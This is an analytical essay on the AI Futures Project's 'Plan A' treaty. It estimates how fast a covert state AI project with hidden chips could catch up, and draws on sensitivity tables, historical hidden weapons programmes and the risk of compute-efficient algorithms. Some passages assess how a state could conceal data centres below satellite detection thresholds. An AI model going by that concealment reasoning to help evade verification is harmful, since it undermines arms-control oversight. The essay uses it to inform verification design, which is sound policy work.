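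More data would reduce only some of these uncertainties. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres could considerably narrow Epoch AI's wide interval for smuggled compute. Measuring the compute elasticity of research would take experiments that AI companies haven't run. And if the formula has the wrong form, better inputs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Changing one input at a time

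A covert project with a hundredfold shortfall in effective compute would need 11.4 years to make it up if its training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year. This figure comes from the formula t = ln(R) / ln(g), and the table shows how it changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Catch-up time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 3-fold to 1.2-fold | 4.2 to 25 |
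| Hardware gap, depending on the share of chips hidden | 18 to 250 | 7.1 to 13.6 |
| Hidden chips that fail each year | none to a tenth | 11.4 to 15.3 |
| Training compute saved by distillation | fivefold to none | 7.4 to 11.4 |
| Largest developer's share of world compute | 9% to 25% | 8.8 to 11.4 |

The hardware gap varies 14-fold, but the time needed to catch up less than doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the gap. Each halving of the covert project's chip stock adds ln(2) / ln(1.5), or 1.7 years, whether the project started with three million chips or thirty thousand. The rate of progress is in the denominator, so if methods improve half as fast, measured in logarithms, catching up takes twice as long. For hardware alone to raise the catch-up time to 25 years, the gap would have to be about 28,000-fold, which would leave the covert project with fewer than 2,000 chips.

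The hardware range is better supported than the progress range, though. It comes from the AI Futures Project's 80 per cent interval for hidden chips, whereas the progress range is a judgement. Its upper end, threefold, is a common estimate of the recent pace, and its lower end, 1.2-fold, is roughly what leaks alone would supply if regulators slowed legal research to 1.3-fold. If governments could somehow hold the covert project's progress between 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold, the time would vary only from 9.8 to 13.7 years, and the size of the hidden chip stock would be the larger unknown.

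The estimate ranges from 2.6 years, for an 18-fold compute gap and threefold annual progress, to 30 years, for a 250-fold gap and 1.2-fold annual progress.

### Errors that go together

The odds of those extremes depend on whether the errors are related. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a state hides enough chips to shrink the gap to a factor of 18, and a one in ten chance that its spies collect enough methods to raise its yearly gain to twofold. Either alone would cut the catch-up time to about seven years, and both together would cut it to 4.2 years.

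A four-year catch-up requires both successes, and if they were independent, the chance of that would be one in a hundred. But the same intelligence service would probably run both operations, and if it were either good at both or bad at both, the chance would be one in ten. The same skill would also help to keep the project hidden. A project with a 15 per cent yearly risk of discovery has about a 16 per cent chance of staying hidden for 11.4 years. A better-run project, with a 5 per cent yearly risk and only 4.2 years to stay hidden, has about an 81 per cent chance.

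American failures would probably happen together too. A government that started tracing chips late, or gave the job to an understaffed office, might also guard model weights badly. The covert project would then get both more hardware and better models.

Other errors partly cancel, because a project with more chips also needs more buildings, electricity and technicians, which makes it easier to find.

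### Where the 0.1 to 1.4 per cent comes from

The AI Futures Project's interval for the share of the world's compute that China could hide comes from a model, because no state has yet diverted chips in breach of a treaty of this kind and there was nothing to measure directly. In a reply under the project's announcement, a team member describes a model of AI progress combined with a "model of black sites", meaning hidden data centres. The team's posts and replies give the result and its main conditions, and the covert project supplement contains the intermediate steps. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and the team remains substantially uncertain.

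The team's interval is symmetric, which is slightly odd. Its median of 1.5 million H100e is 0.75 per cent of the scenario's stock of 200 million, exactly halfway between the interval's ends of 0.1 and 1.4 per cent. Estimates of hidden quantities more often have a long upper tail. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips, for example, is 2.3 times its lower bound, and its upper bound is 2.4 times its median. If those two ratios were equal in the team's interval, with the same lower end and median, the upper end would be about 5.6 per cent.

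The lower ceiling may be justified, since sellers' records limit how many chips a government can leave undeclared. The comparison also depends on the date, because 1.5 million would be a smaller share of the larger stock later in 2029. Still, an 80 per cent interval normally leaves a one in ten chance of a result above its top, and a cautious negotiator would want to know how far above it the result could be.

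### Has anyone else checked?

No group outside the AI Futures Project appears to have published a full estimate of the compute gap and its effect on training efficiency. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is a long outside review, but it discusses objections to the plan and doesn't recalculate the compute figures.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, is the closest thing to an independent check on the hidden stock. It starts from Epoch AI's data, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, which would leave on the order of a million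 chips unaccounted for.

A rough upper bound on the compute missing from public records worldwide is a million H100e, about 5 per cent of the stock and three and a half times the top of the AI Futures interval. The same share of a stock of 200 million would be 10 million H100e, and a legal developer with a quarter of the world's chips would have only five times as much. But the missing compute probably includes plenty of ordinary cloud companies, and one state would have to own all of it for a covert project to be this large. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' accounts should be able to account for more of the chips. The bound also isn't a fully independent check, because it relies on the same Epoch data as most other estimates in this field.

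Koopmanschap and Barten also ask how small a data centre has to be before outsiders can't recognise it. The table applies their analysis to a project of 500,000 H100e.

| H100e at each site | Sites needed | Power per site | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | about 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 50 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an oddly small building |
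| 1,000 | 500 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 5,000 | about 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. This threshold is based on one open study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that researchers haven't studied deliberate concealment enough, and that a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out with full confidence.

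This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's judgement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a state could probably hide any given cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. The scenario's project would need a hundred such clusters. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all hundred stayed hidden would be only 37 per cent. But the chances would not be independent, because one purchasing file or network diagram could expose all the clusters, and a state that knew how to conceal one site would know how to conceal the others.

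Other outside comment is about trust more than numbers. MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues helped to design, calls it a significant challenge to give each party justified confidence that the other has no secret project on undeclared chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A isn't really "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the baseline declarations of compute. He has a point about the arithmetic, because if the opening count missed 1 per cent of the chips in 2029, two million H100e could be outside the system even if every monitored data centre complied with the rules.

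The plan may be more likely to fail because the deal breaks down than because a covert project succeeds. One team member put the chance of a covert project reaching top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the same person put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50 per cent. If both guesses are roughly right, an extra year of political stability could matter more than a slightly better count of the hidden chips.

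### How well have states hidden other programmes?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a germ-weapons programme, using Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as cover. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000 at its peak. Western governments suspected such a programme, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

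By then, Biopreparat had lasted about fifteen years. For most of that time it would have met the AI Futures Project's standard for success, which requires only that the other side lack unambiguous evidence.

The case also suggests that large staffs can keep secrets better than simple calculations imply. If Biopreparat had 15,000 employees on average, it had one decisive defection in about 225,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 2,000 staff would have a 91 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years. At an invented rate of one exposure per 10,000 person-years, the chance would be only 14 per cent. One case is a poor basis for a rate, and secrecy was probably easier for Biopreparat because many employees knew little about the programme's purpose, the Soviet Union restricted foreign travel, and the convention provided for no inspectors.

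Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, while secret work went on in other buildings at the same site. The weapons effort grew after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, employed thousands of people, and stayed largely hidden until the 1991 Gulf War. American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found about twenty.

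Outsiders missed so much partly because Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s and that most analysts considered obsolete. An inspector who expects a covert AI project to occupy one giant building could similarly miss a project spread across a network of small ones.

The next big error was an overestimate. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the search teams concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it. The inspections of the 1990s had worked better than the agencies believed.

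Neither programme is a close match for hidden chips, and the differences favour the inspectors. A laboratory can regrow a germ from a single vial, and Iraq could build calutrons largely from ordinary industrial materials. A covert AI project can't make its own chips, and the few companies that make them keep records of their customers. It also needs far more electricity than a germ laboratory.

Other differences make a covert AI project easier to hide than a covert nuclear programme. Inspectors can swab particles of enriched uranium off a wall years later, whereas a server leaves nothing behind when it's moved. AI chips also have many legal uses, so finding a few thousand in a warehouse would be much weaker evidence of cheating than finding a calutron. The historical record probably understates how long programmes can stay secret, because it omits those that nobody discovered.

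### A much cheaper way to learn

All the catch-up times assume that building a dangerous system takes a great deal of compute and that the amount needed falls gradually. The critics of Plan A who fear a far more efficient learning algorithm expect it to fall suddenly. A covert project with such an algorithm wouldn't need to match other projects' compute to build a dangerous system.

The human brain is their best evidence that such an algorithm could exist. The reader who put the brain's speed at 10^15 operations a second, about the same as an H100's, imagined a secret project raising a simulated brain at 100 times normal speed, so that 25 years of growing up would take three months, and then training copies of it in thousands of specialities. Over those 25 years, or about 7.9 × 10^8 seconds, a brain of that speed would perform

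10^15 × 7.9 × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^23 operations

This is about a twenty-fifth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, and slightly below the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Running the simulation at 100 times normal speed would take about 250 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak. Whether the legal developer had 100 or 10,000 times as many chips as the covert project would make no difference to this first brain.

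Estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude, but even at 10^17 the project would need only 25,000 chips, a twentieth of the scenario's hidden stock. A better objection than a lack of hardware is that nobody knows what program to run. A child's brain also starts with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and the calculation above leaves out the computation that search required.

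In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member told the same reader that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which he said suggests that the problem is hard. He would worry more if someone could show that Plan A would lead to much more effort on the search, and he acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make it easier.

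A long record of failure is only partly reassuring. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts that chance at 1 / (n + 2) after n failures. AI research is about seven decades old, so if no decade has produced such an algorithm, the rule gives a 1 in 9 (11 per cent) chance that the next decade will. That is close to the team's estimate of a covert project's chance of success by all routes.

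The rule also assumes that the next decade will be like the others, but Plan A's 2030s would be very different, with millions or even billions of AI systems working at the level of top human experts. Another commenter on the same page argued that such a world would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the regulations. The team member replied that legal AI research would be transparent and tightly regulated, and that monitoring would make it very hard for a covert project to use the legal systems for its own research.

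This answers the worry about AI research more fully than the worry about neuroscience. Under Plan A, AI experts would work on curing diseases, and some of that work would involve studying how brains learn. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked whether powerful AI would greatly shorten the time needed to emulate a whole brain. Another thought the main obstacle was reproducing neurons' behaviour, not mapping the connections between them. If so, a better brain map wouldn't give anyone a learning algorithm, but years of expert AI labour on reproducing that behaviour might.

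The team's side can also point to the history of algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress they could explain to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. A commenter on the announcement cited a figure of about 90 per cent to argue that a small laboratory is unlikely to stumble on superintelligence, but called the question an important crux. The evidence is real but somewhat circular, because researchers who expected ever larger computers had little reason to spend ten years looking for changes that work best with little compute.

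An algorithm that needs little compute wouldn't completely erase the legal developers' advantage. With a hundred times the hardware, they could run a hundred times as many copies, if the agreement let them use the method. One commenter on the announcement at first dismissed the danger because even a model that learns perfectly might be limited by its size. He withdrew the argument when he noticed that Plan A keeps adding compute while holding back algorithmic progress, so far more hardware would be available if a breakthrough came.

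The dispute leaves almost no limit on estimates of the distance to a dangerous system. The reader who raised brain-like designs noted that the leading company in *AI 2027* used 4 × 10^28 FLOP to create Agent-5, the most advanced AI in that scenario. This is 50,000 times the brain's 25-year total. At 1.5-fold progress a year, the difference equals 27 years of progress, more than the whole effect of any input in the sensitivity table. The two figures describe different levels of ability, since Agent-5 far exceeds humans. But a covert project with thousands of tireless human-level AI researchers might not need anything better to start with.

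To make their case, the critics would need a method that learned a broad range of skills with perhaps a thousandth of the usual compute, and kept that advantage when other teams tried it on models ten and a hundred times larger. A good result on one small benchmark wouldn't be enough, because many methods that work well in small models stop helping in bigger ones. The team would need evidence that a determined search for such methods runs into diminishing returns. Well-funded groups could test this by searching with small, fixed amounts of hardware and publishing how quickly their gains shrank. Unfortunately, a successful search would produce the kind of algorithm people were worried about.

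A less dangerous test is to track how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls. One commenter on the announcement argued that the whole plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need large amounts of compute, and that governments should monitor this as their main warning sign instead of assuming it. They would first have to agree on how to measure the fall, since current estimates range from about threefold to nearly sixtyfold a year.
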